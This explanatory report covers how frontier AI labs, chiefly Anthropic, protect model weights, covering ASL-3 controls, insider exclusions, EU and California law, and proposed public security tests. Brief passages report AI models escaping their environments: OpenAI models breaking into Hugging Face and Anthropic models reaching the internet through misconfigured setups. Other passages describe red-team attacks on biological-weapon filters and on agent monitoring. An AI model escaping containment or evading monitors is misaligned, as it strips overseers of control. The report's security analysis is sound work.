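Anthropic has published an unusual amount about its controls. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is its set of safeguards for models that might help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. By the time it first applied ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had introduced more than 100 new security controls, including egress limits, two-person authorisation and a rule that staff devices run only approved software. About 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security or related tasks, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent range its standard anticipated.

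Anthropic has since changed both its promises and its defences. In February 2026 it stopped defining ASL-3 by a list of required controls, which it had found too rigid, but kept the general aim of strong protection against most attackers. Its risk report that month described ten notable controls, including the storage restrictions and hourly logins. The August report also lists ten, but Anthropic removed its caveats on six of them from the public version. rud.is notes that readers cannot tell which six.

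In April 2026 Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's systems, because the team thought exposure was growing faster than defences. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features. In October Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres. It hopes to complete a strong majority of its listed security improvements by July 2027.

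OpenAI described similar controls in 2024. More than one person had to approve access to the storage holding its research models' weights, and its research network could connect only to internet addresses on an approved list. OpenAI tightened access to weights again after its models broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

The 2025 editions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matched dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels. They recommended level 2 for a model that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. These are recommendations for when a model reaches those capabilities, so they do not show which security level Google has reached.

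The best outside estimate is an informed guess by Thiergart, who thought in May 2025 that most frontier labs were just finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. Thiergart thought a few might have begun on level 4, and some were much further behind. The estimate should be treated with some caution because Thiergart's task force wants labs to invest more in security. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic concedes that no frontier developer can yet stop states that use new chains of unknown software flaws, which supports the upper end of the estimate.

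### Whether Anthropic met its own standard

ASL-3 covers fewer attackers than RAND's level 3, despite the similar name. It aims to stop criminals, corporate spies, and states that attack many targets at once. It does not cover states that single out Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, or "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic counts employees as sophisticated, regardless of skill, if they have or can request access to systems that process the weights.

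RAND's level 3 is meant to stop employees who misuse their own access. ASL-3 does not require this, so a lab could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of RAND's level 3. ASL-3 does require protection against a criminal who phishes an employee with that access.

Anthropic adopted this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4 under the standard. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change a minor revision, but it is hard to see it as minor when it excludes everyone who can open the weights. The timing makes it look as though the company adjusted the standard to fit what it had managed to build.

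Critics also argue that Anthropic failed the standard even after the change. Under ASL-3, Anthropic promises strong protection against corporate spies, yet it runs its models on computers owned by companies with competing models. An executive or data-centre manager at one of these companies might be able to take the weights. Defenders reply that people with such access count as sophisticated insiders, and that a large cloud company would lose far more from getting caught than it could gain from a stolen model.

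The first reply depends on facts outsiders do not have. If most of the cloud company's managers have no authorised access to the weights, the exclusion does not obviously apply to them. If it does apply, a standard that is supposed to cover corporate spies leaves out some of those best placed to steal the weights. The second reply is a reasonable judgement about risk, but it does not show that Anthropic's defences would stop the theft. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by publishing how it keeps cloud staff from reading the weights in memory.

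### Legal duties

The security of weights is now partly governed by law in the European Union and California. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU's 2025 Code of Practice gives companies a way to show that they comply. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on public disclosure.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
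|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that sign it; the Act itself also binds the others | Developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Protection of weights | Set a security goal that covers non-state outsiders and insiders, and take measures to meet it | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights |
| Deadline for reporting stolen weights | Five days | 15 days, if the theft leads to death or injury |
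| Maximum penalty | Under the Act, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The Code suggests measures similar to the controls described above, including a register of every place that holds the weights, limits on who can access them, hardened interfaces and, where appropriate, confidential computing. A company may use other measures if they achieve the same purpose. The Code's requirement to consider insiders is hard to reconcile with a standard that excludes every employee who has access.

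SB 53 leaves a large gap in reporting. If a spy stole a model and used it quietly, the developer would see no one hurt by it, and the theft would not be reportable. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended broadening the definition of a reportable incident to include any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights.

### Costs to research and serving

Some of these controls take little time. If staff make 50 requests for weights a day and wait ten minutes for each approval, the lab loses about eight hours of staff time a day. Deleting unneeded copies takes even less, although someone has to find them. Narrow interfaces take more time, because engineers must build a tool for each kind of research, and a researcher with an unusual idea may have to wait for a new one.

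Isolation has serious drawbacks. RAND thought in 2024 that the measures needed against the most capable states might take about five years to develop. Thiergart was unsure whether a lab could serve customers at all at level 5. Engineers would resist moving to remote sites next to the data centres, and Thiergart thought that compartments as strict as the US government's would slow research too much.

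By October 2026 Anthropic had built prototype environments for working under extreme security and was running real workloads in them to measure how much productivity it would lose. It has not published the result. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but it now plans to run some models for users in isolated environments soon. It had postponed the prototype by several months so that the same people could work on ordinary security improvements. The delay was probably right, since a thief will look for the weakest point first.

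Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at RAND's level 4 for AI systems that could automate the work of large research teams, but Anthropic does not promise to reach this level alone. There may be little time left, since Anthropic considers such systems plausible as soon as early 2027, before the July deadline for its ordinary security improvements.

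### The lack of public tests

Outsiders mostly have to trust labs about how well these controls work. Anthropic hires outside auditors and has testers attack its systems, but it has not published how often the testers reach the weights. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, welcomed the company's new reports but observed that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". Labs have good reasons to hide the details of their defences, but those reasons apply less to the overall result of a test.

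Anthropic publishes the results of test attacks on other safeguards. It reported that an automated system for attacking its biological weapons filters beat the best human attempts on 23 of 24 combinations of question and filter, and tied on the other. An outside tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. No comparable results are public for the egress limits or two-person authorisation.

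*AI Security Priorities* ranks common specifications for top-tier testing as the second most cost-effective project in the field. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests and built the misconfigured environments from which Anthropic's models reached the internet. The paper discloses this commercial interest, and the proposal makes sense despite it.

A useful test would assume that someone has already made a mistake. The lab would give the testers an ordinary employee's stolen login, or leave one outgoing connection open, and ask them to copy out a decoy file as large as a real model. It could then publish what access they started with, how long they took and how much of the file they copied out before anyone stopped them, without revealing their methods.
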